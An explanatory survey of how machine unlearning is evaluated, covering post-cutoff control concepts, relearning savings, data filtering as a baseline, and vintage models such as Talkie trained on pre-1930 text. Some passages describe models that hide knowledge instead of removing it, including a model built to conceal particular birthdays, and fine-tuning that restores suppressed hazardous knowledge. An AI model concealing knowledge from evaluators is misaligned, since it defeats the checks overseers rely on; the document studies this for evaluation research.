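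Suppose a developer wants to remove all knowledge of a well-known 2015 film from a model. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) notes that researchers working with real subjects like this have neither the original forget set nor the rest of the training data, so they cannot retrain the model. They could instead test it on a film first announced after its training cutoff. The score would estimate how the model would do on the 2015 film if it had not been trained on anything about that film. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the two films match.

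| What to match | How to check |
|---|---|
| Type | The questions cover the same facts about both films, such as the director, setting and plot |
| Guessability | A model with a cutoff before 2015 scores about the same on both sets of questions |
| Related knowledge | The model does equally well on questions about the directors' earlier films and the cast |
| Wording | The questions follow the same templates, and the two titles reveal equally much about the plot |
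| Question format | Both sets have the same number of options, with wrong options chosen in the same way, and require an answer |

The 2014 checkpoint of ChronoGPT could provide the guessability check, but it is small and would miss clues that a larger model would use. Its training data also includes nothing from the years just before the newer film, so the check may underestimate how much a current model could guess about that film. A researcher would need dozens of pairs, chosen before the unlearning, because any two films will differ in some way that affects the score.

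Both films should go through the same tests before and after unlearning. These invented scores show why:

| | 2015 film | Post-cutoff film |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90% | 30% |
| After method A | 32% | 30% |
| After method B | 8% | 29% |
| After method C | 12% | 12% |

Method A brings the model's score on the unlearned film close to its score on a post-cutoff film, which it never learned about. Method B pushes the score far below that level, which would reveal the removal. Method C also brings the two scores together, but by damaging the model's answers about films in general. Without the post-cutoff film, B and C would look like the best methods. Even A may have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, so the researcher would also have to test how quickly the knowledge returns with further training.

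Some differences will remain however carefully the researcher matches the two films. A famous film has sequels, imitators and catchphrases, and a model trained on no document that names the film would still pick up some of this. The training data can't reflect a film that nobody had announced by the cutoff. The model also learned about the 2015 film's director and cast partly through the film itself, so matching on what it knows about them now doesn't recreate what it would have known without the film. The new film may also not become as famous as the old one. The unlearning method acts directly on only one of the films, and applying it to the post-cutoff film in a separate copy of the model would show what the method does when there is nothing to remove.

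No published study appears to have built a control of this kind, though one could exist under another name. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) uses a related idea as an unlearning method instead of a test, shifting the model's internal activity on the subjects to be forgotten towards the activity produced by questions about fictitious or unverifiable things. Wei and colleagues have most of the material needed for the control. Their training data includes extra passages, some from Wikipedia articles about events after the cutoff of their main corpus, but they did not use these passages in the unlearning test.

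Their paired models could also help test the control before anyone relies on it. A researcher could choose new concepts to match some of the inserted biographies, then compare the second model's scores on the new concepts with the first model's scores on the biographies. If the scores agreed, a matched control could replace a reference model when retraining is impossible. If they didn't, the difference would indicate how large an error to expect.

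## How fast models relearn compared with learning for the first time

An unlearned model can match a reference model on every test and still hold the deleted knowledge in a form that the tests don't detect. To check for this, researchers train the model on the deleted material again and measure how quickly its scores recover. A quick recovery suggests that the model had kept some of that knowledge.

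It could also mean that the material is easy to learn. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that a relearning time means little without the learning time of a model that never had the knowledge. Such a model is rarely available. Comparing the two times gives the relearning savings:

savings = (cost of first learning − cost of relearning) / cost of first learning

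Learning speed can be measured by the number of training steps, examples or tokens a model needs to reach a chosen score. The savings are the percentage by which this number is lower for an unlearned model than for a model that never saw the material. Suppose an unlearned model needs 20 examples before it can answer 80 percent of the questions about a film. If a model that never trained on anything about the film needs 25 examples, the savings are only 20 percent. If it needs 200, they are 90 percent. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that people relearn material faster than they first learned it, even when they seem to have forgotten it.

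A model can relearn quickly for several reasons. It may have kept the facts, such as who directed the film. It may have practised the format of the questions, so that it only has to learn the answers. Or it may learn facts about any film easily because it knows the actors and the genre. Only the first reason means that unlearning failed, so the comparison model should have the same practice with the format and the same related knowledge.

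### Facts that return without being taught again

Deeb and Roger found a way to test unlearning without measuring how long the model took to learn the facts the first time. They split the unlearned facts at random, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The facts had to be independent, so that learning some would not help the model guess others. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 does not help date the release of Pac-Man. If the model improves on the facts left out of the retraining, that information must have been in the model before the retraining.

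Their definition of removal is strict. An unlearning method U has removed a fact from the parameters θ only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the parameters after unlearning should be no different, apart from the randomness of training.

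Researchers tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One combines gradient ascent on the facts to be forgotten (the forget set) with ordinary training on other text, and another trains the model on wrong answers. The third, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set towards a random direction. The facts to be forgotten included the dates of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge and invented birthdays. For all three methods, when unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent, retraining brought the model back to at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached with the same retraining. This result applies to methods available in 2024.

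The 88 percent recovery figure also doesn't correct for guessing. With four options per question, a model that knew nothing would score about 25 percent. If the original model scored 80 percent, an 88 percent recovery would mean a score of 70.4 percent. That is 83 percent of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

Retraining might itself teach a model something about the facts left out of it, so the method needs a check on a model that never learned any of the facts. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2 percent. Sampling error of up to 5.5 points, together with picking the best of several settings, could account for most or all of the excess over the 25 percent expected from guessing. They could not run this check on the historical events because any current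 model has read about them. Events from after a model's training cutoff would make the check possible.

An unlearning method could pass the test by hiding each fact separately, so that retraining on some would not expose the others. To see how likely this was, Deeb and Roger built a model that concealed particular birthdays while answering questions about others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the concealed birthdays from 32 to 92 percent. The test also can't measure whether a model has unlearned a skill such as programming, because training on some problems improves its performance on the rest.

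### The wording that brings an answer back

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied why retraining a model on some facts can bring back others, by looking at what the retraining text and the forgotten text have in common. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, text on the same topic restored the most, but the more relevant training sets were also larger, so the models received more updates from them. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and took the best score at any step. Placeholder Latin then restored about as much Harry Potter trivia as passages about Harry Potter did. They measured recovery by how much wording the answers shared with the original model's, so part of the recovery may have been a return to ordinary phrasing rather than to the facts.

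Their main experiment is more exact. They used TOFU's invented authors, removed ten of them from Llama 2 7B, and tested whether the model would give an author's full name when told a birthplace and birth date. An answer counted only if it contained the complete name. They retrained the model on one of two sets. One asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for full names in the same form as the test, but for different authors. To measure similarity of form, they used

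similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other) / (length of the longer sentence)

The questions about other authors scored 0.45 against the test questions, and those about the same authors scored 0.23.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors restored none of their names, even though the names appeared in the training text. Retraining on the other authors restored the names within a few updates. Two other unlearning methods showed the same pattern. Yoon and colleagues traced it to the stock phrase that opened each answer, "The full name of the author is". Unlearning had suppressed this phrase more than the names that followed it. Retraining on other authors restored the phrase, and the forgotten names came with it. When the researchers first reworded the forget set in many ways, unlearning suppressed the names as strongly as the phrasing,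 and after 50 steps of unlearning the names did not return.

The two training sets also differ in direction. The questions about the same authors go from name to birthplace, while the test goes from birthplace to name, and models often can't reverse a fact they have learned. Ten authors is a small sample. But nobody could guess a complete invented name, so the model must have kept it. The form of the sentences determined whether retraining could recover it, so slow relearning may only show that the retraining text had the wrong form.

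Yoon and colleagues' main experiments do not include a model that never learned the authors. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, had such a control because they worked with image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch. They used unlearning methods to remove a set of unusual aeroplane pictures, which left the classifiers about 50 percent accurate on those pictures. After further training on only the retained pictures, accuracy on the removed ones rose to nearly 100 percent for many of the methods. A classifier that had never trained on the removed pictures stayed at 50 percent after the same further training, so the rise came from what the unlearned classifiers had kept. With typical pictures, the unlearned and retrained classifiers behaved alike, presumably because any good classifier recognises an ordinary aeroplane.

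### One invented fact with three histories

Unlike these experiments, Zhou's paired runs with invented facts measure how much less training relearning takes than learning for the first time. They are the closest controlled version of the comparison. The model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and each of the 576 facts linked a made-up name to one of eight possible answers. Zhou had screened out the 12.6 percent of candidates for which the model already ranked the right answer first. Zhou used 384 of the facts to choose the settings and the other 192 for the main results.

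The fact in this example is that Myrorak's element is zoridium.

| History | What the model trained on |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Exposure-matched | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha; Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Never seen | Nothing (a separate pool of 192 facts) |

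The learned and exposure-matched histories differ only in the link between name and answer. Each fact was assigned to each history in turn across repeated runs, so the harder facts could not be concentrated in one group.

The model next trained on a stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no reminders of the old ones. Zhou took a copy after 100 steps, when the learned facts had faded most, and taught each fact in the same two sentences whatever its history. The test questions used different wording. The score is the log-odds of the right answer,

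L = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is its probability among the eight possible answers. The gain after u updates is L(u) − L(0), and Zhou averaged it over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Measured this way, the savings are the average gain for learned facts minus the average gain for exposure-matched facts.

Subtracting L(0) matters because the model had not completely forgotten the learned facts. Suppose a learned fact rises from a probability of 0.3 to 0.8 while a matched fact rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Both gain 2.23 in log-odds, so the savings are zero, even though the learned fact was more probable throughout.

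| Comparison | Difference in gain | Updates saved, as a share of first learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and exposure-matched, main experiment | 0.177 | 18% |
| Learned and exposure-matched, repeat with all three histories | 0.170 | 19% |
| Learned and wrong answer | 0.171 | 24% |
| Wrong answer and exposure-matched | −0.002 | −5% |

A gain of 0.177 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) multiplies the odds of the right answer by a further 1.19. The effect is small, but it appeared in all three runs of the main experiment, with every interval above zero. In the repeat, one of the three intervals included zero.

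The wrong-answer history tests whether practice at being asked about Myrorak's element helps the model learn the answer. If it did, wrong-answer facts should have improved faster than exposure-matched ones, and they did not. But learning "queltrium" first may have interfered with learning "zoridium", which could have cancelled out a real benefit of practice. This interference could also have widened the gap between learned and wrong-answer facts, so that gap gives only an upper limit on what the link itself contributed.

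The learned facts still had a head start of about 0.4 nats when relearning began, more than twice the measured savings. Zhou adjusted for this in two ways, by estimating the savings for facts with no head start and by comparing learned and matched facts that started at the same level. The savings stayed positive in every run, and the second method raised them to between 0.22 and 0.26 nats. Few facts in the two groups may have started at the same level, so both methods may rely on extrapolation. However, a head start is more likely to hide savings than to create them. When Zhou ran the test before any fading, the model was already so certain of the learned facts that they gained 4.89 nats less than the matched ones.

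Zhou converted the savings into training steps using the never-seen facts, which took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 0.9. Learned facts reached it about 0.69 of an update sooner than exposure-matched ones, a saving of roughly 18 percent of the updates needed for first learning. This figure is less secure than the 0.177. Zhou tested the model after two updates and after four but not in between, so fractions of an update are interpolated. In one of the three runs, the interval included zero. The count of updates also includes the head start, since a fact that begins closer to 0.9 gets there sooner even if it improves no faster.

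Zhou had planned to compare the histories once the model's answers no longer differed between them, but never reached that point. The only recipe that nearly removed the difference also ruined the model. The planned standard was also too strict, because two models with the same history but different random seeds differed by more than it allowed. This is another reason to train several reference models when judging unlearning.

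All of these results come from one small model, trained on invented facts with three random seeds. Savings could be larger or smaller for facts removed by deliberate unlearning than for facts that faded.

### A language the model could no longer recognise

A related experiment found similar savings in relearning a skill. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why people adopted abroad as small children relearn the sounds of their birth language faster than others learn them, despite having no memory of it. They trained 109-million-parameter speech recognition models on one language, then switched abruptly to another. In the main example, a model trained on German for 8,400 updates before switching to French. Its accuracy on German fell to 25.9 percent, about the same as when the researchers shuffled its input, and its French became as good as that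 of a model trained only on French.

When the researchers returned the German-first model to German, it reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the model that had only known French (95 percent interval 12.3 to 16.2). It also needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than a model that had learned English before French. The English-first model had also learned one language and then another, so it shares that general experience, much as Zhou's matched facts share the names and answers. The two percentages imply that starting with English saved only about 2 percent of the steps, so nearly all of the savings came from the earlier German.

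The researchers also swapped groups of layers between the German-first and French-only models. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process sound before the model identifies speech sounds. The German-first model had therefore mainly kept a way of processing the sound of German, which is different from remembering a fact. It may also have lost less German than it appeared to. The researchers measured the loss by connecting the part that processes audio, which had changed, to the old part that produced German text. The old part may have failed because its input had changed form.

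### The same outputs but different relearning speeds

If a model relearned faster only because its answers still differed slightly from those of a model that had never learned the material, the advantage would disappear once their answers matched exactly. To test this, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions on both languages until the measured difference was close to zero, a closer match than all but a few real attempts at unlearning could achieve.

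When the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the reference model. A third model, which started from random parameters and learned to make the same predictions, was about as slow as the reference model. The copy was therefore fast because it had kept parameters from its earlier training on Korean, not because of matching the outputs.

The bilingual model had trained on twice as many tokens, so greater general skill could explain why its copy relearned faster. A second experiment controlled for this by giving both models the same number of training steps. The forgotten material was multiplication and division, and the reference model was trained on extra English text instead. The copy was again much faster.

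A model can therefore come very close to the reference model's probabilities and still relearn quickly. A possible remedy is to train a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs. Lee and colleagues found that models trained this way relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. Starting from a noisy copy of the unlearned model instead of a fresh one gave much of the benefit with 60 to 80 percent of the compute. The models in these experiments were small. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the method still slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5 percent.

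### Filtered models as the comparison

Some researchers use data filtering, which removes material on a subject before training starts, to produce larger models that never learned that subject. They do this to release models that outsiders can't easily train to do harm, but they can also use a filtered model to measure how long it takes to learn a subject for the first time.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with and some without text on biology useful for both medicine and weapons. Their stronger filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. They compared the filtered models with one trained on everything and then treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on a subject. The filtered models resisted further training on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps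 and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterward withstood.

The two kinds of model differed even more clearly after further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles could only restore knowledge that was already in a model but suppressed. Unlike the circuit-broken models, the filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to understand biology.

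Two later studies used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. Both measured how much training on PubMed, a library of medical research, a model needed to predict PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed either whole documents or only the medical words and phrases within them. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning with RMU, and undoing the removal of words and phrases took 13 times as many.

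*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out the most medical documents, removing up to 20 percent of all tokens. It also tried suppressing medicine during pretraining by taking one gradient ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. The table shows how many millions of PubMed tokens of training each model needed.

| Parameters | Document filtering alone | Removing medical words and phrases | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
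|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression for the largest models and removed more words and phrases than for the smaller ones, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. They pretrained each model only once.

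### Why first learning was so fast

At a billion parameters, filtering alone delayed relearning by only 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a short novel. That is too little text to learn medicine from scratch, so the filtered model must have already learned a good deal of what it needed.

Some of the filtered model's medical knowledge came from text the filter left in. A classifier misses some medical documents, and documents about other subjects mention medicine in passing, such as an article on growing vegetables that brings up salmonella. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations in English pages. Their own document-filtered model still knew some medicine, but it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual words and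 phrases instead, the model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

Related knowledge also helped. Both studies deliberately kept biology in the training data, so the models already knew about cells, genes and viruses and had less to learn from a medical paper. The unfiltered model's performance was also easy to match in one respect, because that model had trained on educational web pages, not specifically on research papers. A filtered model that trains on PubMed can catch up partly by learning how medical papers are written, without learning as much medicine as the unfiltered model.

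The choice of baseline affects any calculation of savings. If an unlearned model needed 0.08 million tokens, its savings would be 20 percent compared with the document-filtered model, which needed 0.10 million, and 65 percent compared with the model that had lost individual words and phrases, which needed 0.23 million. The latter model was also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, which may partly explain why it learned more slowly. A post-cutoff concept has the same weakness as a baseline, since a model that knows the surrounding subject will learn it quickly too.

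### Why the studies rank filtering and unlearning differently

RMU was easier to undo than document filtering in Rathi and Radford's experiment but harder in Glarou and Jaggi's. The main reason is probably that they applied RMU to different kinds of model. Glarou and Jaggi used a model already trained on filtered data, so their comparison shows how much unlearning adds to filtering, which was about 50,000 tokens of relearning at a billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking on an unfiltered model, which had already learned the knowledge. If Rathi and Radford also started from an unfiltered model, as is usual in unlearning, the same explanation fits their result. The two medical studies also used different filtering thresholds and model sizes, so the starting model may not explain the whole difference.

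The gap between 300 million tokens in one study and 0.10 million in another has more to do with differences between the tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked about a narrow set of facts, which a model can't answer from general familiarity with the subject. The medical studies measured how well a model predicts the next word, which depends heavily on style and common vocabulary.

A model's scores before retraining don't show how quickly it will relearn, either after unlearning or after suppression. At a billion parameters, RMU raised the loss on answers to medical questions by 4.69 and suppression during pretraining raised it by 4.09, yet RMU took about a fourteenth as much training to undo. In a smaller model, Glarou and Jaggi varied how the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, kept its running averages. The loss on PubMed rose by 25.2 when ordinary training and suppression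 shared these averages and by 8.1 when they were separate, but the model with shared averages needed less training to catch up.

The model trained with suppression during pretraining needed about 20 times as many tokens to learn medicine as the filtered model did. This is useful to a developer who wants to slow down misuse, although even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of what the model trained on. A model that never trained on medicine would learn it at the ordinary speed, so the suppressed model does not resemble one. Deeb and Roger had warned that relearning time is a poor test of methods designed to make further training harder, because a model can relearn slowly even when it still contains the information.

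## Models trained only on old text

Ending a model's training data at 1930 excludes information about digital computers, nuclear power and the structure of DNA, so researchers don't have to search for documents that mention them. Researchers call a model trained this way a vintage language model, a term from the AI researcher Owain Evans.

Most of what appears after a modern model's cutoff belongs to a subject the model already knows. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), for example, tested models on Cangjie, a programming language so recent that they knew little about it. But those models already knew many other programming languages, whereas a model with a 1930 cutoff should have trained on no programs.

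Researchers can also choose the cutoff date. Ranke-4B, a family of vintage models, has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. An early cutoff also leaves more known outcomes to forecast, such as quarterly figures. About 380 quarters have passed since the end of 1930, whereas only a handful have passed since a modern model's cutoff. But old text is scarcer than web text and in much worse condition.

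### Talkie and its modern twin

Talkie is the 13-billion-parameter model that Yuan and colleagues taught facts from later decades. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They used nothing published after 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. According to the project's model list on Hugging Face (talkie-lm), the twin has the same architecture as talkie and was trained with the same amount of computation.

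The supply of old text limits how large such models can grow. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, containing 242 billion tokens across many languages. That is about 4 percent of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They hoped to release a less capable model, at the level of GPT-3, in summer 2026. No larger vintage model appears to have come out since Talkie. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described Talkie as among the largest in September.

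### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues measured how improbable Talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The measure is

bits per byte = −log₂ p(description) / (length of the description in bytes)

where p is the probability the model gives to the whole description. If a description is 80 bytes long and has a probability of 2⁻⁹⁶, it scores 96/80, or 1.2. The average rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

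In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test that helps rule out the possibility that later descriptions are just harder to predict. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They then tested models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones, and Talkie went from 1.14 to 1.61. The scores of a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed roughly flat from decade to decade.

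The rise shows that these models have less information about later events, but it is a poor measure of how well they can predict them. Talkie will assign a low probability to a sentence about Sputnik because of the name alone, however foreseeable spaceflight was in 1930. A test of foresight would have to describe the event in words that appear in the model's training text.

### Python for a model from 1930

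Levine and colleagues also gave HumanEval, a programming test that some modern models can recite, to pairs of vintage and modern models of increasing scale. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The modern models, which were trained on web pages that include code, did far better than the vintage models, which improved slowly but steadily with scale.

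The vintage models' correct programs were all either one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small edits of the examples. In the most interesting case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write one that decodes it. The model copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since people had written about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931. But the scoring is generous, because a model with a 1 percent chance of making the right edit on each attempt would still have about a 63 percent chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The share of attempts that worked would be more informative.

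The result is still better evidence of what a model can do with material it never saw than a modern model's score on the same test, because Talkie could hardly have memorised the answers. It shows that a model can learn a little of an unfamiliar notation from a few examples, but the correct programs were too simple to show that the model can work out an algorithm.

Talkie did surprisingly well compared with its twin after a developer using the name ricdomolm fine-tuned it on 100,000 records of software repairs. It solved an average of 20 out of 446 repair tasks, or 4.48 percent, according to Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder* page. The modern twin, fine-tuned on records from the same source, solved 5.75 percent, according to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* page. The difference is about six tasks, which could easily be chance. Both models solved so few tasks that the test may also be too hard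 to reveal an advantage from earlier training on code.

### What else differs between Talkie and its twin

Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930, the gap roughly halved. The cutoff alone doesn't explain the remaining gap, which they suspect comes from poor scans and a different mix of subjects.

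Software had to transcribe all of Talkie's training text from paper, and it made many mistakes. One transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has "Emerald Cit4" instead of "Emerald City". To measure the effect of such mistakes, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on the output of conventional transcription software reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the text raised this to about 70 percent. Talkie and its twin therefore did not get equally useful training from the same amount of computation.

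The mix of subjects in the training text probably matters too. Web pages explain school science more often than patents, newspapers and court decisions do. The twin could therefore do better on a question about magnets, even one that physicists could have answered in 1930.

Luo and colleagues identified the wording of the questions as another difference. They used HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept only scenes with fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of them in the prose of the 1800s. For example, baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth.

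| Accuracy | Original | Timeless subjects | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 (cutoff 1900) | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Removing modern subjects made little difference, but rewriting the questions cut Qwen's lead over Talkie from 15 points to less than 2. The rewritten questions can't simply be harder, because the vintage models did as well or better on them. Some of the gap between Talkie and its twin may therefore come from modern wording, which remains after the anachronistic questions are removed. Running the rewritten test on the twin would show how much of the gap comes from wording.

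A closer match for Talkie would be a model trained on recent printed books, newspapers and patents, in the same proportions and transcribed with the same software. Without one, researchers can't attribute a difference between Talkie and a modern model to the cutoff alone. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgments. Talking to Talkie did more than talking to GPT-5.5 to weaken people's belief that their ancestors valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. GPT-5.5 is also much more capable and has a different style, so Yakura and colleagues attribute the effect to Talkie as a whole rather than to its cutoff specifically.

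### How later facts get in

Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but some later facts did reach Talkie. When they asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, dated his presidency from 1933 and listed three of his laws. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so his name could have been a lucky guess, but the laws could not have been, even though the model gave the wrong year for two of them. The report attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. The larger model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

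These facts got past a classifier that looked for anachronistic phrases in each document. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have later introductions or footnotes. A filter that classifies each document as a whole can easily miss a few modern pages in a long old book.

Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits from TypewriterLM's training text, and built its list of tokens from the old text to keep out modern vocabulary. The model still produced the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. They traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Library records may date a series by its first volume, so later volumes had passed the filter. An earlier version of the model had described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the journal of the House of Representatives,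 which began in 1789, had passed the filter in the same way. Outsiders could not trace Talkie's leaks this way when it came out, because its developers had not released the training data (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

Luo and colleagues estimated how much had leaked by describing events to each model and asking what had happened and when. They used 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date correctly. Strict grading required an answer to give the right year and add correct information, while lenient grading did not require the year.

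| Correct answers | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, post-trained | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, post-trained | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low scores on events after the cutoff are only limited evidence against leakage. TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2 percent of events before the cutoff, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, its one correct answer across 1,168 later events would imply that about 16 of them had leaked, though one answer is very little to go on. Talkie scored zero under strict grading, but in a previous run it correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933.

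Transcription systems based on language models make fewer mistakes than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text. The team therefore used conventional software for Talkie and is developing its own transcription system.

Post-training can also expose a model trained on old text to modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its responses, and finally trained it on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. A judge can influence a model without giving it any facts. After this kind of training, an earlier version of Talkie wrote its answers as lists, like those on a modern website.

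Most of the later facts probably still came from pretraining. Under lenient grading, post-training made Talkie about six times as likely to correctly answer questions about earlier events, but only about three times as likely for later ones. If Claude had taught it much about the years after 1930, its accuracy on later events should have risen more.

Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Its training answers could use only words from a passage published before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked, and a version of TypewriterLM wrote the rest. On 263 prompts testing instruction following, one version of TypewriterLM did not differ significantly from Talkie on three of four measures. Avoiding modern answers may therefore do little harm to instruction following, at least in models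 this weak.

### How well the models represent their period

A model can lack later knowledge and still be a poor guide to what people wrote in 1880. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context. For example, one asks how the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu, writing in 1922, might have judged the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had introduced it first. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report that credits Macaulay.

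Underwood and colleagues measured which of several answers a model assigned the highest probability. They also had models write their own answers, and Claude models compared these with real passages from the period. The columns show the percentage of correct choices in the first four rows and scores out of 100 in the last two.

| | Filling in missing text | Writing to fit a context | Knowledge and inference |
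|---|---|---|---|
| *Choosing an answer* | | | |
| Talkie, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on old text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| *Writing an answer* | | | |
| Talkie, post-trained | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie chose better than its twin in all three categories. Much of its lead on missing text probably comes from familiarity with old prose, since modern models tend to choose answers in modern wording. Fine-tuning on old text brought Qwen close to Talkie in that category, even though Qwen had already trained on a lot of modern text.

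Talkie may also have trained on some of the correct answers. Underwood and colleagues drew many of their texts from Institutional Books, a collection that Talkie's developers also used. Underwood's team checked four modern models for memorised passages and found none, but did not check Talkie. A test made from old books can overlap with a vintage model's training data, just as HumanEval can overlap with a modern model's.

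When the models had to write their own answers, GPT-6 Astra did far better than Talkie. It also matched the date better. A classifier trained to date prose placed its answers an average of 4 years too late, compared with 12.6 years for Talkie. Excluding text from after 1930 does not train a model to distinguish 1850 from 1920, and Talkie was probably trained on more text from the later decades.

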